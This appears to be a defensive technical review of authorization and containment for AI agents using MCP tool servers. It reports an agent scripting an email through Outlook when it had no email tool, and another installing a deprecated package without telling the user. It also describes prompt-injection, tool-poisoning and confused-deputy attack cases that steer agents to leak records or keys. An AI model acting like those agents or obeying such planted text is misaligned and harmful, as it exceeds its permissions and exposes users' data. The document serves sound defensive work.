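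An attacker can then register a malicious application with the proxy and send the user a link that starts a new authorization. The calendar service recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips its consent page. The proxy completes the authorization and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's application, which can now use the calendar as that user.

The calendar service's record is accurate, because the user did approve the proxy. The flaw is that the proxy treats that approval as covering every application behind it. MCP requires such a proxy to record which applications each user has approved. Before the proxy sends the user to the calendar service, it must show its own consent page with the application's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the authorization code.

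This attack relies on dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself automatically. According to Model Context Protocol, the July revision deprecates dynamic registration in favour of the metadata files used in step 2, but keeps it for compatibility. A proxy that accepts metadata files should also ask for consent to each application, since an attacker can publish one too.

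### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In standard MCP authorization, each user approves each tool server separately. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) criticises the use of this model in companies, where every new employee has to connect many services one by one. The security team can't enforce a consistent policy or see all the approvals in one place, and an employee may connect a personal account to a work tool. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that constant prompts lead to "consent fatigue", which is similar to the approval fatigue among Claude Code users.

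The alternative is an optional MCP extension, also called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June 2026. It moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees log in to their work accounts. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the sequence:

1. The employee logs in to the AI application through the identity provider, which gives the application proof of the login.
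2. The application asks the identity provider for access to a particular tool server. The identity provider checks the company's policy, for example whether the employee belongs to the right group.
3. If the policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed statement of the employee's identity.
4. The application exchanges this statement for an access token at the tool server's own authorization server, and then calls the tool server as usual.

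The employee never sees a consent page for an individual server. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Carleton reports that Anthropic had added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and that seven server providers, including Atlassian and Figma, supported it by the June announcement.

This answers the criticism about administration fairly well. Users also no longer pick an account, so it is harder to connect a personal one by mistake. But Model Context Protocol's claim that revocation takes effect "immediately" is probably too strong. The identity provider can refuse new requests at once, but it plays no part in ordinary tool calls, so an access token the application already has may keep working until it expires. A company that needs faster revocation should ask how long each server's tokens last.

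Central approval can also increase the damage from a confused deputy. Under the old model, an agent couldn't reach the finance system if its employee had never connected it. Under the new one, according to Carleton, at first login employees get every server their groups allow, so an agent that fixes bugs may start with access to tools it will never need. The identity provider decides whether an employee may use a server, not whether a particular task needs it. An administrator can limit this access by giving agents narrower permissions than the employees they work for.

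### Tokens that narrow with each delegation

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. If the coding agent starts a sub-agent to look up a customer's settings and gives it a copy of its own token, an injection in the sub-agent can use everything the token permits. A narrowing token avoids this. Each time an agent delegates work, the new token keeps only those permissions that are both in the old token and in the new restriction:

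```text
A0 = permissions the user granted
Cn = restriction added at delegation n
An = A(n-1) ∩ Cn,  so An ⊆ A(n-1)
```

If *A0* covers all customer records and all issues, and *C1* permits only reading customer 83's record, the sub-agent can read that record and nothing else. It can restrict the token further for another sub-agent but can't restore permissions the coding agent removed. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, MCP's current authorization rules limit a token to one server but don't narrow its permissions at each delegation.

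Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that does this in about 160 lines of Python. It signs every token with a secret key, so an agent can't remove a restriction without invalidating the signature. Each token is short-lived and tied to the identity of the program that received it. For comparison, they built a default system in which all agents share one broad token and the model decides whether an action is allowed. All four attack scenarios they ran succeeded against the default system and failed against the broker.

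| Scenario | Why it worked by default | What the broker does |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text turns the agent's authority to the attacker's purpose | Only the model judged the action | Refuses actions outside the delegated task |
| An attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere | The token worked for anyone who had it | Checks that the sender is the program the token names |
| Injected text makes the agent seek more permissions | Nothing outside the model set a limit | Issues only tokens that are as narrow or narrower |
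| An attacker takes over a sub-agent | The sub-agent had the full token | Limits the sub-agent to its part of the task |

Four scenarios prove very little, particularly when the same people wrote the attacks, the defence and the default system it was compared with. The default system was certain to fail, because the attacker controls the model in these tests and the system had no check outside the model. Even if the four attacks had been a random sample of independent attacks, a broker that stops only half of all attacks would have had a 1 in 16 chance of stopping all four.

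The paper's larger tests provide less evidence than their size suggests. The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, but guessing a valid signature is practically impossible with any sound signing method, so this mainly tests for crude coding errors. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 under the shared token, but the 1.5 reflects how small the simulated tasks were. The 11 attacks on the broker's own design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token, are more informative. All 11 failed, although a stolen token worked in a further test where the attacker could also present the victim program's identity.

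Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A broker on a separate machine would add a network delay, but that delay would probably be small compared with the model's response time.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the broker's code. The tests did not use a live model, and the two list an evaluation with one as future work.

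The paper's claim to block the confused deputy also needs a qualification. The paper defines a confused deputy as an agent that is authorized to act but uses its authority in a way nobody intended. The broker can refuse only actions outside the agent's authority, so it stopped the version in the paper's test but would miss an attack that uses only the permissions granted for the task. A useful further test would give a live model permission to read one customer's record and to comment on a public issue, then plant an instruction to copy the record into the comment. The broker as described would allow both calls.

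## Checking tool calls at a gateway

A narrow token limits which actions an agent may take, but whether to allow a call often depends on its details, such as whose record the agent is trying to read. A tool gateway can check those details. It controls which tools the model sees and which calls go through.

A gateway turns a tool server into a brokered resource, which differs from a direct connection in several ways:

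| | Direct connection | Brokered tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Address on the agent's egress allowlist | The tool server's | The gateway's |
| Holder of the server's credentials | The agent's client | The gateway |
| Tools the model sees | Everything the server offers | Only what the policy permits |
| Check on each call | The server's own, if it has one | The gateway's, then the server's |
| Record of calls | A separate log at each server | One log at the gateway |

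In the coding-agent example, the company also has to remove the issue tracker's address from the agent's egress allowlist, or the agent's code could bypass the gateway. The local server for the customer database has no network address, so the gateway has to start it somewhere the agent's code can't read the database password. The drawback is that the gateway holds credentials for every server, so an attacker who breaks into it could use them all.

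### Reads and deletions at the same address

Many web services use GET to read an item and DELETE to remove it, so an inspecting egress broker can tell the two apart. In MCP, both are POST requests to the same path, as in these slightly shortened calls to the tracker:

```text
POST https://tracker.example/mcp
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_issue", "arguments": {"number": 412}}}

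POST https://tracker.example/mcp
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_issue", "arguments": {"number": 412}}}
```

An egress rule that permits `tracker.example` permits both, even if it also specifies the path and the method.

Developers of tool servers can make the same mistake. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49291* describes a flaw in mcp-memory-service, which stores notes for agents. Its ordinary web API required write permission to add or delete a note, but its MCP endpoint required only read permission to run any tool, so a read-only token could delete notes.

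### Filtering the list and authorizing the call

A gateway can apply its policy at two points. When the client sends `tools/list`, the gateway leaves out the tools that this agent and user are not allowed to use. The Model Context Protocol allows the list to vary with the request's authorization, so clients need no changes to work with a filtered list. When the client sends `tools/call`, the gateway checks the agent, user, tool and arguments, and forwards the call only if a rule permits that combination.

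The agent and the user need separate rules because a company may trust a developer to delete issues without trusting the developer's agent to do so. Each rule has to identify the tool's server, since two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The name a server gives itself may not be unique, so the administrator should assign the identifier. Permitting every tool that a server labels as read-only would be unwise, because MCP clients must treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

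Red Hat describes a gateway that applies both checks. An authorization component reads the user's permissions from their login token and puts the permitted tools in a signed list that expires after five minutes. The gateway verifies the signature and filters out tools that aren't on the list. In Red Hat's example, a developer, Alice, sees four tools from three servers. When her agent calls one of them, the gateway reads the tool's name from the call and checks that Alice has permission for that tool on that server. The sample policy has no rules about the call's arguments.

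Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a policy check for its agent gateway in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The check runs outside the agent's code and uses Cedar, an open-source policy language. According to AWS, the gateway gives Cedar the user, the tool, the arguments and the gateway's own identity for each call. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user called John process refunds of less than $500. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, according to the consultancy Xebia.

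AWS checks the refund rule against each call separately. The rule can use the call's arguments and the claims in the user's token, but not a record of earlier calls. It would therefore permit John's agent to make ten refunds of $499. To cap the total, the company would need to keep a running total elsewhere, perhaps in the refund service. AWS also lets teams write rules in ordinary language, which it converts to Cedar. An administrator should read the converted rule before using it, because a poor conversion could permit calls the team meant to block.

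### Hidden tools that still run

If a gateway only filters the tool list, any client that knows a hidden tool's name can still call it. Tool names are often in public documentation, and planted text can also supply one. A client may also keep using an old list after an administrator has removed a tool from the policy. Lists now carry an expiry time, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

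mcp-server-kubernetes, a tool server for managing Kubernetes clusters, had this flaw. Three of its settings, including a read-only mode, removed tools from the list, but the server ignored those settings when a call arrived. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) calls the control "effectively cosmetic" and rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. An operator who turned on read-only mode would have seen the dangerous tools disappear and had no obvious reason to suspect a problem. Version 3.6.0 fixed it.

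A server can also check calls on one route but not on another. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases lets administrators set the permissions required for each tool. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) reports that the server enforced them only for the newest protocol version it supported. A client with a read-only token could run administrative tools by declaring an older protocol version or none. Toolbox version 1.4.0 fixed this, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14537* (2026) records another gap in versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0. If an operator had turned on an older web interface, outsiders could call protected tools through it without logging in.

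These flaws were in tool servers. A gateway that ran its own check on every call would have contained any attempt by the agent to exploit them, provided the agent had no other route to the server.

The call check is especially important for an agent that writes and runs code. That code can try to connect to the gateway and send its own `tools/call`, bypassing the filtered list and any approval prompt in the AI application. The company can restrict this by letting only the agent program connect to the gateway, as the egress policy for the tracker did. The gateway should still check every call, because a call may name any tool on any server.

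When the gateway checks calls soundly, filtering the tool list adds less security, but the model makes fewer calls that the gateway has to refuse and doesn't have to read descriptions of tools it can't use. A gateway that filters by user must also mark the list as private, because a shared cache could serve one user's public list to another. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) treats this as a security bug.

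### Rules for the tracker and the database

A gateway can enforce the task-specific permissions for issue 412. If customer 83 reported the bug, the company's software records both numbers for the task, and the gateway applies these rules, in an invented format:

```yaml
default: refuse
agent: bug-fixer
user: any developer
task: { issue: 412, customer: 83 }

permit:
  - tool: tracker/get_issue
    arguments:
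      number: any integer

  - tool: tracker/add_comment
    arguments:
      number: task.issue
      text: at most 2000 characters

  - tool: customers/get_record
    arguments:
      id: task.customer
      fields: only [plan, settings, app_version]
```

Every argument in a rule has to be present in the call, and the gateway refuses any call with an extra one. Here is how it would decide some calls:

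| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `get_issue`, number 398 | Permit | The agent may read any issue |
| `delete_issue`, number 412 | Refuse | No rule permits this tool |
| `get_record`, customer 83, settings | Permit | Everything matches |
| `get_record`, customer 84, settings | Refuse | The tool is permitted, but not for this customer |
| `get_record`, customer 83, settings and card number | Refuse | One of the fields is forbidden |
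| `get_record`, customer 83, no fields given | Refuse | The server might return the whole record |
| `add_comment`, issue 350 | Refuse | The task concerns another issue |
| `add_comment`, issue 412, containing customer 83's settings | Permit | The arguments satisfy the rule |

Filtering couldn't have stopped the request for customer 84, because the agent needs `get_record` to do its job.

The customer number must come from the tracker's record of who filed the issue, or from the developer. If the company's software took it from the text of the issue, an attacker could choose whose record the agent may read. If the number comes from the reporter's account, an attacker who files an issue gives the agent access only to the attacker's own record. An outsider could still plant text in an honest customer's issue.

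Argument rules also can't use facts that the call doesn't contain. The company might want to forbid comments on public issues, but an `add_comment` call doesn't show whether issue 412 is public. The gateway would have to look it up, or the tracker would have to enforce the rule.

### The headers of the July 2026 specification

Before July 2026, a gateway had to parse the JSON body of each message to find out which tool it called. Under the current specification, every request over HTTP repeats the method in a header called `Mcp-Method`. A tool call also repeats the tool's name in `Mcp-Name`:

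```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.example
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: add_comment
```

A gateway can use these headers to send the call to the right server or count calls to a tool without reading the body. Körbächer gives the example of a security team that wants at most ten database queries per customer per minute. He writes that platform teams used to decline such requests because parsing every body took too many resources and broke too easily. But the headers are encrypted in transit, so a proxy that only relays traffic can't read them.

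#### When the header and the body disagree

The headers copy values from the request body, but the server acts on the body. If the header named `get_issue` and the body named `delete_issue`, a gateway that read only the header would approve a deletion. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error (code -32020). The server must do the same if a required header is missing.

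Older versions of the protocol have no such requirement. A gateway that bases its policy on the headers should therefore check the declared version and refuse requests that declare an older version or no version. Körbächer urges platform teams to add this check immediately, but his sample configuration applies it only to requests whose region header begins with `eu-`. Other requests fall through to a final route that doesn't check the version. He describes the version rule as illustrative, and anyone who adapts the sample should add the check to every route.

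Even then, the gateway depends on the server to compare the header with the body correctly. Model Context Protocol's own documents differ on whether that is acceptable. The release announcement says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", but the proposal that introduced the headers forbids gateways from trusting the header values in security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them.

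The proposal's position is safer, though a gateway can still use a header to refuse a call early. If the header names `delete_issue`, either the call is forbidden or its header doesn't match its body, so refusing it blocks no valid call. Before the gateway permits a call, it should read the body and compare it with the header itself.

Tool names with non-ASCII characters arrive encoded, and the gateway has to decode them before applying a rule. Without decoding, a gateway that uses an allowlist will block a legitimate tool, and one that uses a blocklist will let a forbidden tool through.

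#### Arguments that stay in the body

A server can mark an argument so that clients also copy it into a header. The specification's example is the tool `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query. The client copies the region into the `Mcp-Param-Region` header and leaves the query in the body. A rule that checks only headers could block queries to a particular region, but it couldn't distinguish a query that reads one row from one that deletes a table.

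Only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values can go into these headers, and servers shouldn't mark sensitive values. The tracker could mark the issue number, but a server couldn't mark the `fields` argument of `get_record`, because it is a list. The gateway therefore has to read the message body to enforce the rule against reading card numbers. The database server in the example runs locally, so its messages have no HTTP headers.

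### Written allowlists and *Prompts Don't Protect*

Telling the model which tools it may use would be simpler than running a gateway. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tests this approach on three models with 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some name the forbidden operation, some only imply it, some claim special authority, and the rest begin with a harmless step that leads to a forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

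Uppala ran every task under three conditions and counted how often the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, written allowlist | Forbidden tools removed by a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The rates without guidance are less alarming than they look, because nobody had told the models that any tool was forbidden and it was reasonable to choose the one that fitted the request. According to the paper's abstract, models choose forbidden tools at these rates even when instructed not to, but the paper's own results contradict this. The written-allowlist column is the fair test of whether instructions work.

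That column probably overstates the problem for Claude Haiku, because the test forced the models to call a tool every time. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the written allowlist, Haiku made no call on 99% of them, while Llama and Qwen declined only 13% and 35%. The requests differed from those in the first experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Haiku breaks the rule less often when it can decline. All three are small models, and stronger ones may obey a written list more reliably. A written list of 500 tools also adds about 25,000 tokens to each request, by Uppala's estimate.

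The 0% follows from the design. A model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list, so any model and any 200 tasks would have given the same result, as long as the proxy worked and the tools were labeled correctly. This guarantee is stronger than the test alone could provide, because 200 tasks without a failure are still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%. Uppala's proxy also checks each call, so it would have blocked a forbidden call even if the model had seen the tool.

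The result does not measure how a model uses its permitted tools. With the forbidden tools removed, Llama still called a tool on 71% of the requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Such a call might be a harmless search or an unwanted change to a record, and the proxy allows either if the tool is on the list.

With filtering, Llama's success rate on permitted tasks was 82.1%, up from 77.9% with the written allowlist, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy refused no permitted calls, so Uppala attributes the differences to the models seeing a different set of tools.

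The proxy added a median of 1.5 milliseconds per request, and added more than 2.5 milliseconds to one request in twenty. Uppala measured this on a single machine. A gateway elsewhere on the network would be slower, but users would be unlikely to notice because a model usually takes at least half a second to respond.

### Shells, fetch tools and browsers

Uppala's proxy uses labels such as "payments" or "developer" to decide which tools to show. That works if each tool does one kind of thing, but a shell tool can run any command and a fetch tool can request any web address, so no label describes what they can do. For example, if a script-running tool labeled "developer" could access a payment key, a developer agent could use the tool to charge a customer's card. Uppala's measure would still be 0%, because it counts only which tool the model chose.

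bengreenberg, in *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, retells a story from Michael Forrester of Accenture about an employee who wanted an agent to send an email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so it wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook with the employee's own access. This is a second-hand anecdote and doesn't show how often agents do such things. But the story involves no attacker, only an agent trying to finish its task with what was already on the machine.

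Argument rules do little to restrict a shell, because the argument is itself a program. A gateway could permit only the command that runs the project's tests, but a coding agent can edit the tests first, so the command runs whatever the agent has written. Coding agents nearly always have a general-purpose tool.

The environment in which the tool runs therefore has to set the limit. bengreenberg suggests starting from an action and listing every route by which the agent could perform it, along with whose identity the service would see on each. For deleting issue 412, the list might look like this:

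| Route from the agent's shell | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Connect directly to the tracker | The egress broker, because only the gateway may reach the tracker |
| Send `delete_issue` to the gateway | The gateway's check on each call |
| Call the tracker's ordinary API with a stored token | The egress broker, and the absence of any token in the sandbox |
| Use a browser that is logged in as the developer | The absence of any such browser session in the sandbox |

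A tester should try each route, as with the negative tests for the network. bengreenberg also recommends that the service itself refuse the action, since every route ends there. The tracker could give the agent its own account without delete permission, which would help even if the company had overlooked a route.

If the shell tool runs outside the sandbox, for example in a tool server on the developer's laptop, most of these barriers no longer apply. The script can use the developer's saved logins and network access, and the gateway receives only a permitted call to a permitted tool. An administrator who allows such a tool should assume that the agent can do anything the developer can do from that laptop.

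A fetch tool on a remote server bypasses the agent's egress broker, as Tavily's page extraction can. The gateway could check the address in each call, but it would miss any redirect that the fetch tool follows. A safer design sends the fetch server's traffic through an egress broker whose allowlist is at least as narrow as the agent's.

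## Admitting and confining tool servers

A gateway rule that permits `tracker/get_issue` assumes that the program behind the name `tracker` is the one the company approved, and that the tool still does what it did then. The rule also covers only the messages between agent and server, although the server is a program that may have files and network access of its own. A company therefore has three questions to answer about each server:

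| Question | Class of attack | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the approved server? | An impostor with a similar name, or a new owner of an abandoned domain | A list of approved servers and a way to verify them |
| Are its tools still those approved? | Instructions in a tool's description, or a definition that changes after approval | A stored record of each definition to compare with the current one |
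| What can its process reach? | A compromised server that reads files or sends data out by itself | A default-deny sandbox around the server |

An approved server can later change its tools, and the code behind a tool can be malicious even if the tool's definition hasn't changed.

### Is this the approved server?

An HTTPS certificate proves that the client reached the host named in the address, and OAuth determines whether the user may use the server. Metere points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) that neither shows whether the company has approved that server as a source of tools. An attacker can get a valid certificate for any domain they own.

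If a server's operator lets its domain expire, someone else can register the domain and take over an address that is still on the company's list. The security firm OX looked for such domains among 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers, which shared 5,095 hostnames. OX's research lead reports in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that 2.3% of the hostnames, or about 117, no longer resolved to an address. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from any agent still configured to call the old server, probably with access tokens attached, and could reply with planted instructions.

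Six hostnames in 5,095 is about 1 in 850, and the article doesn't report whether any agent still called them. The finding shows that taking over a server can be cheap, but it doesn't show that it happens often. OX also has an interest in alarming numbers, because it sells security products and the article advertises its full report and a webinar. Accounts of the sample also differ, since the article mentions five registries and *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names three.

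A listing in a public registry is weak evidence that a server is safe. OX Security reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. This is hard to reconcile with the later article's claim that MCP marketplaces have no review, since GitHub's registry is one of the three that Muncaster names. A company is better off keeping its own list of trusted servers, like the "living catalog" Microsoft describes for its internal use.

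The agent also shouldn't choose which server to install. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers research by Glow Labs, part of a security vendor, on sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the package's name from the model's training data. In one session, the agent looked the package up, saw a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user. One of the deprecated servers, which controls a browser, has a flaw that lets a prompt injection run any command on the machine, and its maintainers won't fix it.

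The 98% figure suggests that instructing the agent to be careful won't be enough, though it doesn't measure how often agents choose badly, because Glow Labs studied only sessions that had already gone wrong. In the coding-agent example, the egress policy lists the exact package files the installer may download, so it would also stop the agent from installing an unapproved server inside the sandbox.

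### Attested admission

Metere proposes allowing an agent to use a server only after the server presents a signed document. His company, Enclawed, ships this mechanism in its agent software.

Someone the company trusts, perhaps its own security team, signs a JSON document offline, and the server publishes it at a fixed path. The signature covers the server's identifier, publisher and version, and the most sensitive class of data the server may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". It can also cover a list of hosts allowed to present the document. The AI application holds a list of signing keys it accepts and the sensitivity levels each key can be used to approve. Enclawed's strict version locks this list at startup, so a compromised agent can't add a key.

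When the application connects, it makes these checks in order:

1. It fetches the document and confirms that it describes an MCP server and has a signature.
2. It looks up the signing key and refuses one that is unknown, expired or not authorized for the claimed level.
3. It verifies the signature.
4. It confirms that the server's level is at least as high as the connection requires.
5. If the document lists hosts, it confirms that the server's host is among them.

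In the strict version, a failed check blocks the connection. The open version issues a warning and lets the application decide whether to continue. Even after a server is admitted, each call must name a tool on a closed list kept by the application, and the application repeats the admission checks before it sends the call.

The software logs each admitted connection with the level and key, each refusal or warning with its reason, and each forbidden tool call with the tool's name. A chain of hashes links the entries, so an auditor can detect a changed or missing one. But the published list of events doesn't include permitted tool calls, so an investigator would need another log, such as the gateway's, to find out what the agent did with an admitted server.

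#### A copied document

The signed document is public, and none of the five checks proves that whoever now runs the server is its original operator. Someone who bought an expired domain could publish a saved copy of the old document. The signature would still be valid and the host would match. Unless another control such as mutual TLS identified the server, the copy would work until the signing key expired or an administrator removed it. Metere lists per-document expiry dates and a way to revoke compromised keys as future work.

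If the document names no hosts, a copy works from any address. Metere recommends naming them, but his sample document doesn't. A stronger design would include the server's public key in the signed document and make the server prove on each connection that it holds the matching private key.

#### What the tests show

The software passed all 48 of Metere's repeatable tests, which included 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid documents. It refused every one of these without sending a forbidden call. Metere then had a small language model invent attacks, and the software also refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged documents that the model produced.

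The large numbers add little, as with the random tokens in Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, because the model had no signing key and the software compares tool names exactly. Metere makes much the same point about the design. The hand-checked attacks are better evidence because they exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which failed to tie a document to particular hosts. Metere fixed it by adding the host list.

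The work began because Enclawed wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server, but that server doesn't publish a signed document. The software therefore skips the check and relies on a locally signed extension that fixes the server's address and permitted tools. In a live test with Gmail, it sent a permitted call and refused a forbidden one. For public servers, the useful part today is the local list of servers and tools. Signed documents could help a company with its own servers. They would help more widely if many operators adopted one format, which is why Metere proposes adding it to MCP.

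### Are the tools still those approved?

Metere's signed document doesn't include the tools, and the application's list contains only their names. A server can therefore keep a tool's name, such as `get_issue`, and change everything else about the tool. Metere acknowledges this problem and leaves it to a separate monitor.

In tool poisoning, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, an attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. The instructions can take effect even if the model never calls that tool. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested a server whose only function was to tell the time. Its description contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that the model would make through a different server.

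An operator can also wait until after approval to add malicious instructions. In another test, a weather server changed its tool description after the third call, adding instructions for the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve API keys. A reviewer who tried the tool twice would have found nothing wrong.

A gateway can catch such changes by storing a hash of each definition at approval, including the description and the argument schema:

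```text
At approval, after a person has read the definition:
    approved["tracker/get_issue"] = hash(whole definition)

Each time the gateway fetches the server's list:
    no approved hash       -> hide the tool
    hash differs           -> hide it, refuse calls, alert a reviewer
    hash matches           -> show it
```

The gateway should put the definition into a standard form before hashing it, so that reordering its fields doesn't cause an alarm. It could also keep the approved text and show the model that copy, so that a new description never reaches the model without review. The drawback is that correcting a spelling mistake disables the tool until someone approves the change.

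Hashing can't help if the reviewer missed an instruction in the original description. It also doesn't cover the text a tool returns, which differs from call to call.

Approving a tool can also permit more than the user intended. Muncaster describes an OX test of Claude Code with Claude Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user approved with "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. According to OX's summary, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour and that the model's ability to detect malicious content isn't a security boundary. A stored hash wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't require changing the tool's definition, but the gateway's check on the arguments of each call could have blocked the second request.

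### Local code and remote servers

A server can also keep its definitions and change the code behind them. How much a company can do about that depends on where the server runs:

| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer can read | The code that will run | Only what the operator publishes |
| When the code can change | When the company installs a new version | At any time, without notice |
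| What the company can confine | The server's files, network and credentials | Only the data and permissions it gives the server |

The Hacker News notes that a remote operator may run entirely different code from what it publishes, so a clean repository is little reassurance. Anthropic addresses this by continually reviewing the servers in its own connector directory. It advises treating any other remote server as untrusted and testing it first with fake data. Such a test should expose a carelessly written server, but a malicious one can behave well until it receives data that looks real.

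A local server's code can change between runs unless someone pins its version. Many local servers start through `npx`, a command that downloads a package and runs it. Without an exact version, it may fetch a newer release than the one the company reviewed. A pinned version doesn't receive security updates automatically, so someone has to watch for them and approve each new release.

Reviewing a server's code is also difficult. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used an AI agent to search the code of about 19,000 servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model left just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent built on a different model, which accepted 438 (19%). Either most of the original findings were wrong or the last agent missed many real flaws. Either way, a company would be unwise to approve a server on an automated scan alone,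 and it should expect some servers built in good faith to have exploitable bugs.

### A local server as a second way out

Suppose an attacker gets malicious code into a new release of the customer-database server, and the company installs it on a developer's laptop. The server already has the database password, so it can read the customer records and send them to the attacker over its own connection. That connection doesn't pass through the agent's sandbox, egress broker or tool gateway, so they can't block it even if they are all working correctly.

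An attacker who supplies a compromised tool server doesn't have to fool the model, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't help. This is a good reason to treat such suppliers as a separate kind of adversary from attackers who plant instructions in content, as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) does.

#### Why Cowork moved its local servers

Anthropic once ran Claude Cowork's local tool servers inside the virtual machine that confines the agent's code. It later moved them onto the user's computer, for three reasons:

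- The servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine.
- Updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on.
- Some servers had to interact with programs on the user's computer, such as databases, and so had to run there anyway.

Anthropic now treats a local server like any other software a user might install, and trusts administrators to decide which servers, if any, to enable. Claude Desktop already worked this way.

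Cowork's virtual machine is hard to audit because it shows up in a company's security software as a single opaque process, and the software can't inspect what runs inside. Moving a server out of the virtual machine may improve visibility less than hoped. According to Help Net Security, the software detects only a trusted program installing a public package, which looks routine.

The need to reach local programs is the strongest of the three reasons, but it doesn't justify moving the tool servers out entirely. A server that uses one database needs a connection to that database, but not access to the user's files or the whole internet. Anthropic says that moving the agent loop out had little effect on security, but it makes no such claim about the tool servers, which also used to run inside.

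An administrator who enables a server to look up customers may also be giving its developers access to everything the user can open. Anthropic says that tool calls in Cowork and Claude Code pass through proxies that enforce file and network policy and can inspect the results. But a proxy for tool calls may not intercept connections that the server opens itself.

#### A policy for the database server

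The customer-database server needs its own default-deny policy, enforced from outside its process. In an invented format, it could look like this:

```yaml
server: customers
default: refuse
network:
  - database.internal.example:5432
files:
  - read: /opt/customers-server
environment:
  - CUSTOMER_DB_PASSWORD
other_programs: none
```

With this policy, the malicious release could still read customer records, but it could not connect to the attacker. It could still plant instructions in its replies to try to make the agent send the records out, but that attack would have to get past both the model and the gateway's rules.

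Each local server should have its own sandbox. If the database server shared a sandbox with a server that fetches web pages, a compromised fetch server might read the database password and could send it out over its network connection.

### AgentBound's permission manifests

Writing such a policy for every server takes a lot of work. AgentBound, a research system from the University of St. Gallen, tries to generate much of the policy automatically. It is modeled on Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs.

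Each server comes with a manifest, a JSON file that lists general permissions such as reading files, reading environment variables or connecting to the network. When the agent starts the server, the user approves the details, such as which folder and web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and variables, with a firewall that allows only the approved hosts. A request for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list stops the server from running. The server's code needs no changes.

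The container downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, which gives a malicious package the same opening that Codex cloud's setup phase does. It would be safer to install the package beforehand, in a container without secrets, and start the installed copy with the firewall already in place.

#### What the 80.9% measures

Bühler and colleagues had language models read the code and documentation of 296 popular servers and write a manifest for each. They report 80.9% accuracy, but they didn't check all 296. The figure comes from developers' replies about 96 of them, and a second check used hand-written manifests for 48:

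| Check | What counted as accurate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' replies | The developer accepted the manifest as correct and complete | 80.9% |
| Hand-written manifests, by permission | The two manifests agreed on one permission for one server | 787 of 816, or 96.4% |
| Hand-written manifests, as a whole | The two manifests were identical | 28 of 48, or 58% |

About 74% of the 96 developers never replied. The published percentages fit 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 open discussions, which makes the 80.9% acceptance rate 17 out of 21 decided cases. Even if those 21 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%. Developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

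The 96.4% is higher mainly because it gives credit for easy decisions, such as leaving out camera and microphone access, which few tool servers use. The 58% is more relevant to someone who wants to use a generated manifest without reading it.

As with allowlists, omitting a needed permission is a safer error than including an unneeded one because it causes a visible failure. The paper reports that 23 of the 29 disagreements were omissions, but its overall precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 suggest slightly more unneeded permissions than omissions. These results could be consistent if the scores are averages over servers, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

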